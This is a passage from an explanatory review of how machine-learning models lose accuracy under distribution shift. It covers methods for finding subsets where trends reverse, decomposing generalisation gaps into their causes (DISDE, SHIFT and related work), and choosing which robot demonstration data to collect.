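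| Tumour patches, one hospital | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Sketches of objects | 250 of 3,929 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.19 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

An obvious objection is that selecting images to find a reversed trend will itself produce one. Suppose model F gets 900 of 1,000 images right and model E gets 800. Both are right on 700 images, only F is right on 200, and only E is right on 100. If an evaluator removes 150 of the 200 images that only F gets right, F scores 750 of the remaining 850 and E scores 800. The worse model now appears better on 85% of the test, and the evaluator could do this with any two models that make different mistakes.

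Salaudeen and colleagues answer that the correlations come from models that played no part in the selection, which makes them a good test of whether the reversal is an accident. If the mistakes of E and F were random, two new models with the same overall accuracies would score about 90% and 80% on the 850 images, and the reversal would disappear. The reversal remained on the chest X-rays but nearly disappeared on the sketches, with a correlation of 0.01 on subsets of 750, so the method doesn't succeed on every dataset.

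The held-out models aren't fully independent, because a random split can put closely related network designs in both the selection and test groups. The team therefore repeated the chest X-ray experiment with different families of designs in each group. The reversal was weaker but still there. In contrast, models that match images with text and had not been trained on these datasets showed a correlation of 0.94 on the selected X-rays. The team points out that the ID and OOD images may both be unfamiliar to such models, or both familiar. In either case, whether a subset shows a reversal depends on how the models were trained as well as on the images.

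Some of the results are also weaker with rank correlations. The Terra Incognita figure shrinks from −0.77 to −0.22, which is weak by Salaudeen and colleagues' own cut-off of 0.3, and the sign changes for the tumour patches and the sketches. The team says that its conclusions don't change when it uses ranks, which is true of the chest X-rays and the online comments but not of these three datasets. A few models with unusual scores may account for much of the reversal in the three.

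A subset's size can also overstate how many images contribute to a reversal. In the example with E and F, the reversed subset has 850 images, but F does worse than E on only 100 of them. Both models are right on 700 of the others, which make the subset larger without contributing to the reversal. The 55,000 chest X-rays may also include many images on which all the models do equally well, so we can't conclude that better models fail on 77% of patients.

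The cause of the reversals is also uncertain. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute them to spurious correlations and argue that the selected cases are not simply hard or mislabelled, because the most misclassified cases have a correlation near zero. For chest X-rays, the correlation is exactly zero for subsets of up to 1,000 images, probably because every model gets all of them wrong, leaving no variation to measure. It rises to 0.84 for subsets of 55,000. The comparison shows that OODSelect isn't just picking hard images, but it doesn't rule out wrong labels. On a mislabelled X-ray, a model is marked right only if it makes a mistake, so better models score lower, including models that the search never used. Radiologists could check for this by relabelling a sample of the selected images.

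To act on a subset, a hospital needs to know which future patients belong to it. The search gives no rule for this because it uses the correct answers to choose the cases. In the chest X-ray subset, 68% of images had a label for a less common condition of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% in the full test, a real but small difference. For ordinary photographs, the team asked language and vision models to describe what set the subsets apart and got inconsistent answers. OODSelect is therefore more useful as a warning that an average may hide a subset with different results than as a way to identify the patients at risk.

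### A curve over distance from training

An evaluator can also sort the OOD cases by distance from the training data, divide them into bins and calculate the gap in each. Suppose model H has a gap of 10 points in all five bins, while model I has gaps of 0, 2, 6, 12 and 30 points from the nearest bin to the farthest. If the bins are equally large, both models average 10 points. A customer with 60% of cases in the nearest bin, 30% in the next and 10% in the third would see a gap of 10 points with H and 1.2 with I. For a customer whose cases are mostly in the farthest bin, H would have the smaller gap.

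Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, applied this idea to language models trained by reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for correct final answers. They took 44,785 problems from four benchmarks, turned each into a list of numbers with a network called a sentence encoder, and used an automatic method to group the problems into three clusters. They then trained a specialist model on the 2,000 problems closest to the centre of one cluster.

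The team measured the distance of every other problem x from the centre c of those 2,000 problems:

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{e(x)\cdot c}{\|e(x)\|\,\|c\|}$$

Here e(x) is the encoder's list of numbers for the problem. This cosine distance is 0 if e(x) and c point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. The team sorted the remaining 42,785 problems by distance, split them into five equal bins and drew 80 test problems from each. The table shows the specialist's accuracy minus the same model's accuracy before the extra training, in percentage points, for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5.

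| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.25 | 6.50 | 5.00 | 1.25 | −2.50 | 3.50 |

The larger specialist gained 3.5 points on average over the original model but did worse than it on the farthest problems. For the smaller specialist, the gains and losses nearly cancel out. These figures are differences between two models on the same problems, not generalisation gaps. If the farthest problems are harder, both models will do worse on them, and subtracting one model's accuracy from the other's removes much of that effect, which a plain gap curve would include. From the nearest bin to the farthest, the larger specialist's accuracy fell by 9.75 points more than the original model's did.

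Chen and colleagues describe the specialist's accuracy as collapsing below that of the original model. With 80 problems in a bin, one problem is worth 1.25 points, so the losses in the farthest bin amount to two or three problems. If the two models differ in success on 10% of the problems, the margin of error for each bin is about 7 points. The steady decline is better evidence than the negative values, because five unrelated numbers would fall in descending order only once in 120 times. Both models show the decline, but this adds less evidence than it would if they had been tested on different problems.

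The result also depends on how one measures distance. A sentence encoder responds to wording and topic, so two questions about trains may be close even if one needs simple division and the other needs calculus. Measuring from a single centre also ignores how the training problems are spread around it. A test problem that nearly copies a training problem at the edge of the set counts as farther away than one near the centre that closely resembles no training problem. Measuring the distance to the nearest training example would avoid this, though one odd training example could then make a test problem look familiar. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another encoder or distance measure could change the boundaries.

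This study measures distance only from the 2,000 problems used for the extra training. It ignores the much larger collection the original model had already learned from, so a problem in the farthest bin may still be a familiar type. Distance can also depend on a problem's source. One of the four benchmarks is made up of Spanish medical exam questions, and if many of those fell into the farthest bin, the curve would partly reflect a change of subject. An evaluator should list the sources in each bin and repeat the analysis with a second measure of distance.

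Problem difficulty can serve as the scale instead. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained five versions of the 7B model, each on mathematics problems of one difficulty level. Their average accuracy across all levels ranged from 78.6% to 80.1%, while their accuracy on the hardest level ranged from 52% to 64%. But the version that scored 64% had trained on those same problems. On new problems of the hardest level, it scored 52.5%, and the five versions ranged from 47.5% to 55%. Each bin needs its own held-out cases, or the breakdown can show differences that come from memorised answers.

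Measuring distance alone won't reveal every failure. Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the OOD images farthest from the training images, as measured by CLIP's image features. On these images, models with better ID scores usually still had better OOD scores, without the reversals that OODSelect found. A shortcut can fail on a case very similar to the training data. For example, a harmless comment that mentions a religion may differ by only one word from a comment in the training set, but a classifier that has learned to link that word with toxicity will still label it toxic.

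## Finding out what caused the gap

The size of the gap doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a model that predicts whether a person has a job loses 9 points of accuracy in each of two new regions. The first region has more older people, whose employment is harder to predict from the recorded features. The developers could retrain the model on the data they already have and give older people more weight. In the second region, people are less likely to have a job than people of the same age, sex and family situation in the training region. Reweighting the existing data wouldn't teach the model this difference, so the developers need new labels, or a new feature that accounts for it.

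*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), a method for finding out what caused the gap. It suits a team that has enough labelled target cases to test a model but too few to train a new one.

### Splitting the loss into three terms

DISDE works with losses, so the gap is the loss on the target distribution Q minus the loss on the training distribution P. Let R with subscript P be the model's average loss on training-distribution cases with input x, and R with subscript Q its average loss on target cases with the same input. If the two differ, the relation between input and label has changed for that input. An evaluator can only make this comparison for inputs that occur in both distributions. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that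 are common in both:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

S is a mathematical construction, so the evaluator cannot collect cases from it and instead approximates it by reweighting real cases. The evaluator first trains a second classifier to estimate, from the inputs alone, the probability π(x) that a case comes from the target data. With equal numbers of training and target cases, each training case then gets the weight π(x) and each target case the weight 1 − π(x). A training case therefore counts for more the more it resembles the target data. If the numbers are unequal and α is the target's share of the pooled cases, the evaluator divides both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)).

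This gives four average losses: training cases as they are, training cases reweighted to S, target cases reweighted to S, and target cases as they are. The differences between neighbours add up to the gap:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar cases}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar cases}}$$

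Here is an invented example in which age is the only input.

| People | Share in training | Share in target | Share in S | Loss in training region | Loss in target region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Older | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The training loss is 0.75 × 0.27 + 0.25 × 0.39 = 0.30. It rises to 0.33 when we keep the training region's losses but use the even mix of S, to 0.37 when we then switch to the target region's losses, and to 0.39 when we also switch to the target's own mix. The gap of 0.09 therefore splits into 0.03 from harder familiar cases, 0.04 from a changed relation and 0.02 from unfamiliar cases.

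Cai and colleagues attach a remedy to each term.

| Large term | What it suggests | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar cases | The target has more of the cases that the model already found hard | Reweight the existing training data, or use another method of adapting to the new mix of inputs |
| Changed relation | The same input goes with different labels | Label new target data, or add features that make the relation stable |
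| Unfamiliar cases | The model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training | Collect and label such cases, then retrain or fine-tune |

The size of a term doesn't show how many points its remedy will recover. In the example, the first term is 3 points because older people have a higher loss even in the training region. Reweighting may help if the model fits them poorly because there were few of them, but it won't help if their employment is simply less predictable. A mixed-to-test reference is meant to expose this same difficulty.

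The split also depends on the mix used to compare the two regions. The changed relation adds 6 points to the loss for younger people and 2 points for older people, so it accounts for 5 points over the training mix, 4 over the shared mix and 3 over the target mix. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of S, and their qualitative conclusions changed little. They also warn that the boundary between the first and third terms is partly arbitrary. In the example, the third term is 2 points even though older people make up a quarter of the training data and so are not really unfamiliar.

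### Census and satellite experiments

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on 2018 US census data, using a model that predicts whether a person is employed. The model, trained on data from West Virginia, scored 70% there and 61% in Maryland. They left education out of the features so that the relation between the features and employment would differ between the states. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated, so people with the same recorded features have different chances of being employed in the two states.

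Two further tests used training samples that were younger than the target, the general population. One sample contained only people aged up to 25, and the other contained all ages but too many people in that group. The table gives the three terms in percentage points, and the target accuracy before and after the remedy.

| Training data and target | Harder familiar cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases | Remedy | Target accuracy |
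|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, tested on Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education as a feature | 61% → 70% |
| Up to 25 only, tested on all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Train on more cases of all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many up to 25, tested on all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

The terms have standard errors of 0.3 to 1 point, so DISDE clearly identified the kind of shift the team had created in each case. But it didn't identify education as the missing feature behind the 6.3 points. Cai and colleagues already knew that, but an analyst who didn't would have had to guess. For the sample of young people only, they checked which feature the domain classifier relied on most and found that it was age, as expected.

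The third row fits the remedy table less well. Its largest term is the one for unfamiliar cases, which would suggest collecting new data, but Cai and colleagues chose reweighting because the first term had grown and the sample included people of every age. Accuracy rose by 11 points. They report only one remedy for each case, so the results show that the chosen remedies worked, but not that the others would have failed.

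DISDE can also help explain why a remedy failed. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with a domain-adaptation method called DANN on satellite images from WILDS. The training images were from before 2013 and the target images were from 2016 onwards. DANN uses unlabelled target images to train a network whose internal features look the same for both sets, but it was no more accurate on the target images than ordinary training.

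For this test the team decomposed the loss by the network's internal features instead of the raw pixels. With ordinary training, the gap was 7.4 points, of which 2.8 came from harder familiar cases, 4.6 from unfamiliar cases and none from a changed relation between features and labels. DANN cut the part from harder familiar cases to 0.3 and the part from unfamiliar cases to 1.5, as intended, but the changed relation now accounted for 5.3 points, because images with similar features had different labels in the two periods. This can happen when the two sets of images should differ. If the later images contain twice as many building sites, for example, a network can only make the two sets look alike by giving some building sites the features of something else.

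DANN's total gap was 7.0 points, slightly smaller than with ordinary training. Its target accuracy was no higher, so the gap must have been smaller because its ID accuracy was lower, which is not an improvement.

### How often the relation changes in tabular data

Many methods for handling distribution shift assume that the relation between input and label stays the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used DISDE to check how often that holds in tabular data. Their benchmark, WhyShift, draws on five datasets about income, moving house, health insurance, taxi journeys and road accidents. They examined 169 pairs of places or periods between which the accuracy of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, fell by more than 8 points. A change in the relation accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs,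 and for more than 60% of it in 70.2%. The paper's introduction says it was the main cause in 80% of pairs. These figures come from the 2023 conference version, which Liu and colleagues have since revised, most recently in August 2025.

The pairs are not a random sample of shifts, because they exclude small drops and many share a source or target state. The cause varies widely across the seven settings that Liu and colleagues selected for closer study. The last column gives R², which measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy across 22 training methods with 200 configurations each.

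| Prediction | Training → target | Drop (points) | Due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journey over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income over $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
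| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last setting by sampling because they found so few natural cases in which changes in the inputs dominate. Accuracy on the line, the linear trend between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, holds fairly well in the two settings where the relation between inputs and labels changes little, and poorly in the other five. Among those five, the fit isn't consistently worse when changes in that relation account for a larger share of the gap, so we can't use the share to predict how poorly the line will fit.

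They suspect that relations change so often in tables because tables omit so much relevant information. Two people in different places may have the same age, job and education but earn different amounts for reasons nobody recorded. An image or a text, by contrast, usually contains most of what a person needs to label it.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the people most affected by the change in the relation between personal characteristics and income from California to Puerto Rico. They trained one income model on each place, reweighting both datasets to the shared distribution, and then fitted a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagree. The tree identified college graduates in fields such as management, business and education. Across five types of model, adding 250 cases from this group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 random Puerto Rican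 cases.

That is promising for a team with a small labelling budget, but finding the group also requires labelled target cases. Liu and colleagues had a target sample of 4,000, and a team with that many labels could train on all of them. Liu and colleagues call the result preliminary and the whole case study a heuristic illustration.

The team suspected that language might matter, because the occupations in the group depend on communication and Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking. They added English proficiency from the census records as a feature, which reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature did not significantly improve the California models' results on South Dakota, so a feature that narrows one gap may not narrow another.

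### From kinds of shift to single variables

DISDE attributes a loss to all the inputs together or to the relation as a whole, but a developer often wants to know which variable to investigate. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. In a graph of hospital data, age might influence vital signs, and both might influence the risk of death. The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor for each variable, which is that variable's distribution given its direct causes. Any of these factors may change between hospitals.

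The method then divides the rise in loss among the factors using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players. It changes the factors from their training version to their target version one at a time, records how much the loss rises at each step, and averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. In the invented employment example, which has two factors, changing the mix of ages first adds 6 points and changing the relation afterwards adds 3. In the opposite order, the relation adds 5 and the mix adds 4. The averages are 5 points for the mix and 4 for the relation, which happen to match the DISDE totals.

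The graph matters because the same loss can belong to different factors. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a model that predicts Y as φX. In one world, Y causes X and the average of Y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, X causes Y and the average of X moves by the same amount. In both worlds the squared error rises by

$$(1-\varphi)^2(\mu_2^2 - \mu_1^2)$$

If φ = 0.5 and the average moves from 0 to 2, the rise is 1. All of that rise is due to Y in the first world and to X in the second. Data on the two variables can't in general determine which world applies, so someone has to supply the graph.

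Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on data from four hospitals in the Midwestern United States and tested on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. They had removed older patients from the training data to create a known shift. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When the team added older Midwestern patients to the training data, the drop in performance shrank by 36.6%. Retraining on the few Southern patients, alone or combined with the Midwestern data, did less well. The attribution was a useful guide to choosing a remedy, but it didn't predict how much the remedy would help.

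They also applied it to the tumour data, training simple classifiers at each of the five hospitals and testing them at the other four. Most of the loss came from differences in the images, and little came from a change in how images relate to labels. This agrees with the suspicion about staining and with what Liu and colleagues say about images, though these classifiers are not the network behind the 22.9-point gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest altering the training images in targeted ways or using domain-adversarial training. Domain-adversarial training failed on satellite images, so a method designed for gaps caused by inputs may not work even when inputs are the cause.

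Few teams have a reliable causal graph. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't need one. It first splits the gap by kind of shift, in a fixed order that changes the inputs before the relation between inputs and outcome. In the employment example, this would give 6 points for the inputs and 3 for the relation. The method then scores each variable by how well a hypothetical shift in that variable alone reproduces the pattern of losses across different kinds of case, and calculates confidence intervals for the scores. Defining these shifts still requires causal assumptions, such as that the chosen variable comes before the others, but a shift that explains the pattern badly gets a low score.

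One model predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy fell from 70% on general patients to 53% on patients with heart failure, mainly because the inputs differed. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages didn't show which variables caused the drop. The decomposition singled out two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance-use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, since over 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. The uncertainty intervals were too wide to rank one diagnosis above the other.

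Performance can also drop sharply for one group while the average drop looks too small to investigate. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIFT, a framework for finding such groups. The user first sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss that matter, for example 5% of cases and 5 points. SHIFT then tests whether any subgroup above that size has lost more than that amount, once for changes in the inputs and once for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If one has, SHIFT tests whether a shift in one or a few variables could explain the loss.

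The results of SHIFT's two rounds have to be read in opposite ways. The first round raises an alarm when the data contradict the assumption that no subgroup is badly affected. The second flags a variable when the data fail to contradict the assumption that this variable explains the loss. Tests on small samples rarely reject an assumption, so a small sample tends to produce few alarms in the first round and many flagged variables in the second. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each distribution, the first round detected a changed relation in a subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 26% for the better of two older tests. Because the first round can miss such changes, a team that gets no alarm can't conclude that every subgroup is safe.

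Three of these studies examined the same shift, in which a model of public health insurance was trained on data from Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Liu and colleagues attributed 62% of a 16.5-point drop to the changed relation. Feng and colleagues measured a drop from 84% to 66% and also attributed it mainly to the changed relation, with income as the most important variable. Singh and colleagues measured a drop of 13.7 points and found that both kinds of shift harmed subgroups. One subgroup, about half of the target cases, lost 19.4 points. They found that demographic variables could explain the losses.

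The teams agree that the relation changed, but they attribute the change to different variables. This is partly because Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as background and never ranked them, while Singh and colleagues tested variables in five broad groups. Each team's answer is the best among the candidates it chose.

Singh and colleagues then compared three ways of updating the insurance model. Retraining it for everyone raised its AUC from 69.2% to 73.0%, whether they used all variables or only the employment-related ones that an older method had flagged. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, using only the demographic variables, raised the AUC to 74.8%. The intervals for the three updates overlap, so it is uncertain whether the targeted update is better overall. A stronger argument for it is that it doesn't change predictions for people outside the subgroup. In one subgroup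 harmed by retraining on all variables, the AUC was 41.8% after that retraining and 66.4% after the targeted update, although this subgroup is small and both figures have margins of error of more than 15 points.

### Overlap, labels and proof of cause

All these methods need labelled target cases, because they start from the model's losses on those cases. They also need overlap between the two distributions. In one census test, the training data included no one over 25, so there was no way to compare older people's employment before and after the shift. DISDE attributed the whole loss on older people to unfamiliar cases, including any part that came from a changed relation. Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't allow such a case, because it requires every target input to be possible in the training distribution.

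Two domains can have almost no overlap without anyone noticing. If the domain classifier can identify nearly every tumour slide's hospital from its colour, almost all the weight goes to a few odd slides, and the reweighted averages are as uncertain as a test on those few. Near-perfect classifier accuracy is a warning sign. The evaluator can then decompose the gap using features that ignore colour, but a loss that counted as unfamiliar input in terms of pixels may count as a changed relation in terms of the new features, as it did with DANN.

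DISDE also requires a score that is an average over individual cases, so it can't split the gap in macro F1 for the wildlife photographs or the worst-group gap for the online comments.

Even a precise split doesn't prove a cause. A large term for a changed relation could come from a missing feature, a recession, or a survey that counts part-time work differently, and each would need a different remedy. The best evidence comes from changing the suspected cause and measuring again. Singh and colleagues did this with another readmission model, which lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits under both kinds of shift. The team checked the data and found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently, so neither reweighting nor new labels would have been the right remedy.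 After they corrected the number, the test for changed inputs no longer found a significant loss in any subgroup.

A robotics team can likewise rerun a test with only the lighting changed, but nobody can change only the language of Puerto Rico. Adding English proficiency as an input closed most of that gap, yet language may not be the cause. A model trained in California could learn that people with little English earn less, and so correctly predict lower incomes in Puerto Rico even if the real cause is something else, such as the local economy. An evaluator could test this on Puerto Ricans who speak fluent English. If the model still overestimates their incomes, something other than language lowers them.

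## Using the gap to decide what data to collect

A team that knows where its model does worst, and roughly why, still has to decide which data to collect next. The domain with the largest gap isn't always the best choice, because new data may close that gap slowly, or closing it may help few users.

### Gap size and marginal gain

Suppose a model has a 20-point gap in domain A, which accounts for 5% of its use, and an 8-point gap in domain B, which accounts for 60%. The team estimates that 1,000 new labels from A would raise accuracy in A by 2 points, and 1,000 from B would raise accuracy in B by 1 point.

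| Domain | Gap | Share of use | Part of the overall gap | Gain in the domain | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5% | 1.0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| B | 8 | 60% | 4.8 | 1 | 0.6 |

The gain in overall accuracy is the gain within the domain multiplied by the domain's share of use. A thousand labels from B therefore raise overall accuracy six times as much as a thousand from A. Closing A's gap completely would raise overall accuracy by only 1 point, and about 1,700 labels from B would achieve the same if the rate of gain held.

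In general, let q with subscript g be the share of domain g, c with subscript j the cost of a batch of data from source j, and ΔS the change in domain g's score that the batch brings about. The value of the batch for its cost is

$$V_j = \frac{1}{c_j}\sum_g q_g\,\Delta S_{g,j}$$

The sum covers every domain because data from A can also raise or lower the score in B. The table assumes that this doesn't happen and that labels from A and B cost the same.

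The team can't infer any of these gains from the size of the gap alone. A domain may have a large gap because its cases are hard for any model, so more labels will help little. The gap may also have a cause other than a lack of data, as with the hospitals that counted emergency visits differently. DISDE can help the team decide whether to reweight, relabel or add a feature, but the team still has to estimate the gain.

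A team may still have good reasons to choose A. Average accuracy treats all errors alike, but A is the better choice if an error there does more than six times as much harm as an error in B. That could be true if A were seriously ill children and B were adults having routine checks. The team may also have promised a minimum score for every group. If A is 10 points below the minimum, reaching it would take at least 5,000 labels, and probably more because gains tend to shrink as data accumulate. Until then, the team could avoid using the model in A.

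The shares of use can be misleading too. A may account for only 5% of use because the model works badly there and people have stopped using it. If a better model brought them back and A's share rose above half of B's, labels from A would be more useful even when judged by the average.

### Gaps by factor in robotics

The best evidence on these choices comes from robotics, where teams control what they record. They can change the tablecloth or move the camera between recordings, whereas a hospital can't choose which diseases its patients have. The studies below use imitation learning, in which a model learns to control a robot from demonstrations that people have recorded.

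In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured a separate gap for each feature of a robot's surroundings. Their model was trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations and had to pick up six kinds of object, such as a drink can, from a counter. In tests with a real robot, they changed one feature at a time and recorded how often the robot succeeded.

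| Change | Success rate (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | – |
| New backgrounds | 88.9 | 2.8 |
| New lighting | 83.3 | 8.4 |
| New distracting objects | 80.6 | 11.1 |
| New table textures | 52.8 | 38.9 |
| New camera angles | 45.8 | 45.9 |

Each figure comes from at most a few dozen trials, so the order of the two hardest factors is uncertain, but the difference between these two and the rest is large enough to trust.

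A gap of this kind depends on the training data as much as on the factor. The real demonstrations all had the same camera angle, but their backgrounds varied a good deal. Xie and colleagues suggest that this variety explains why their real results differed from those in Factor World, the team's simulation, where new backgrounds were harder than new lighting or distracting objects. When they raised the number of simulated training environments from 5 to 100, the largest gap for any factor fell from about 40 points to less than 10.

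The team may not need to record demonstrations from many camera angles. Xie and colleagues point out that keeping the camera in nearly the same place would improve performance greatly, and this requires no new demonstrations. Randomly cropping the training images also helped with new camera angles and, more surprisingly, with new table textures. Both remedies take less work than recording new demonstrations, so a team should try them before estimating how much new demonstrations would help.

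Data from other tasks also helped. Only 35.2% of the demonstrations came from the same setting as the tests, and the rest showed the robot doing things like opening a fridge. Without those other demonstrations, the model did about as well under the original conditions but much worse under most of the changes. The team also trained a model on a mixed set the same size as the in-domain set. It did about as well on most factors as the model trained on the in-domain set, despite having far fewer demonstrations of picking things up. With new distracting objects, however, it succeeded in 44.4% of trials, compared with 75.0% for the in-domain model.

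### Choosing combinations and environments

Testing or recording every combination of factors takes a lot of work. N factors with k values each have k^N combinations, but a team needs only about kN changes to the scene to show each value at least once. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained on each value can handle combinations that weren't in its training data.

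They compared several recording patterns. In L, they start from a base scene, change one factor, and return to the base before changing another. Stair also changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes, which gives a wider range of combinations for the same effort. In simulation with two factors, both patterns came close to full coverage after 20 changes, while full coverage took 100. With five factors, only Stair did substantially better than choosing combinations at random.

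The real robot had to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. The five factors were the type and position of the fork, the type of container, and the height and texture of the table. Each factor had four values, which gives 1,024 combinations. L and Stair each used 16 combinations, with ten demonstrations per combination, and a comparison set had 160 demonstrations of the base scene alone. Some models were also trained on BridgeData V2, an existing public collection of robot demonstrations. The results table shows the number of successes.

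| Recording pattern | Existing data | Unseen pairs, same kitchen (of 90) | New kitchens (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base scene only | Yes | 22 | 1 |
| L | No | 28 | 11 |
| L | Yes | 59 | 24 |
| Stair | No | – | 0 |
| Stair | Yes | – | 31 |

The 160 demonstrations of one scene were nearly useless in new kitchens, even with the existing data, so the variety accounts for the improvement, though variety alone wasn't enough. Stair's advantage over L is less certain, because L did better than Stair when the models trained without the existing data.

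A team can't save effort on every pair of factors. The model handled 8 of 9 unseen combinations of fork type and table texture but only 2 of 9 combinations of fork position and table height. Fork position and table height both affect how the arm has to move, so an unseen combination may require a grasp the model wasn't trained on. Xie and colleagues had found that changing two factors together was usually no harder than changing the harder one alone, but the pairs they tested on a real robot involved only changes in appearance.

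*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) is about whether to record in more places or more often in the same place. The researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. In their main experiments, a robot had to pour water from a bottle into a mug or put a computer mouse on its mat.

For each task, they recorded demonstrations in 32 environments with a different object in each, then trained models on subsets of the data. Performance in unseen environments with unseen objects rose steadily with the number of environment–object pairs. More demonstrations also helped, but only up to about 50 per pair, or 400 for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. A team that recorded 1,600 demonstrations with only 8 pairs would therefore waste about 1,200 of them.

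The researchers recommend 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each. They tested this on two new tasks, using data that four people recorded in one afternoon. In eight unseen environments, the robot succeeded at folding towels in 87.5% of trials and at unplugging a charger in 90.0%. Success rates varied widely between environments, with standard deviations of 17 and 14 percentage points. The tasks were fairly simple, and the researchers expect more dexterous ones to need more demonstrations.

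They fitted a power law, in which the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the number of pairs doubles. By this fit, a score of 0.99 out of 1 for placing the mouse would take 1,191 pairs. They didn't test this prediction, which extrapolates from six points to 37 times the largest number of pairs they had used.

### Factored scaling curves

These studies give general advice, but a team with a particular model needs to know which factor to vary next. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate the marginal gain for each factor from demonstrations that the team already has. In their recommended version, they group the factors into pairs, such as lighting with table texture, and proceed as follows:

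1. Take an initial set of demonstrations, each of which varies one factor.
2. Remove all the demonstrations that vary either factor in one pair, then put them back in equal steps, training a new model at each step. Four models are often enough.
3. Measure each model's success rate over the whole range of target conditions.
4. Fit a curve to these success rates and extend it to predict the effect of K further demonstrations.
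5. Repeat this for the other pairs and compare the predicted gains.

If n is the number of demonstrations that vary pair i, and m with subscript i is the number of all other demonstrations, the fitted success rate is

$$\hat\Phi_i(n) = 1 - a\,(n + m_i)^{b}, \qquad a > 0,\; b < 0$$

With n_i such demonstrations already in hand, the predicted gain per new demonstration is

$$P_i = \frac{\hat\Phi_i(n_i + K) - \hat\Phi_i(n_i)}{K}$$

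The team can then give the whole budget to the pair with the highest P_i, a rule that Zha and colleagues call Top, or divide it among all pairs in proportion to P_i, which they call All.

Suppose there are 150 demonstrations, 60 of which vary the first pair of factors and 60 the second. Training on the full set gives a success rate of 60%. Without the first pair's demonstrations the rate is 40%, and without the second pair's it is 56%. Restoring the first pair's data makes the training set five-thirds as large and cuts the failure rate by a third, from 60% to 40%. Adding 100 demonstrations to the full set would also make it five-thirds as large, so the curve predicts that the failure rate would fall by another third, to 26.7%, a gain of 13.3 percentage points. The same calculation gives a gain of 3.6 points for the second pair. Under Top, all 100 new demonstrations would go to the first pair.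 Under All, 79 would go to the first pair and 21 to the second.

Every pair's curve ends at about the same point, because the last model always trains on the full set. The ranking therefore depends on how much each pair's existing data helped, and the method assumes that more of the same data will keep helping. The success rate covers all target conditions, so the estimate includes any effect of one factor's data on the others.

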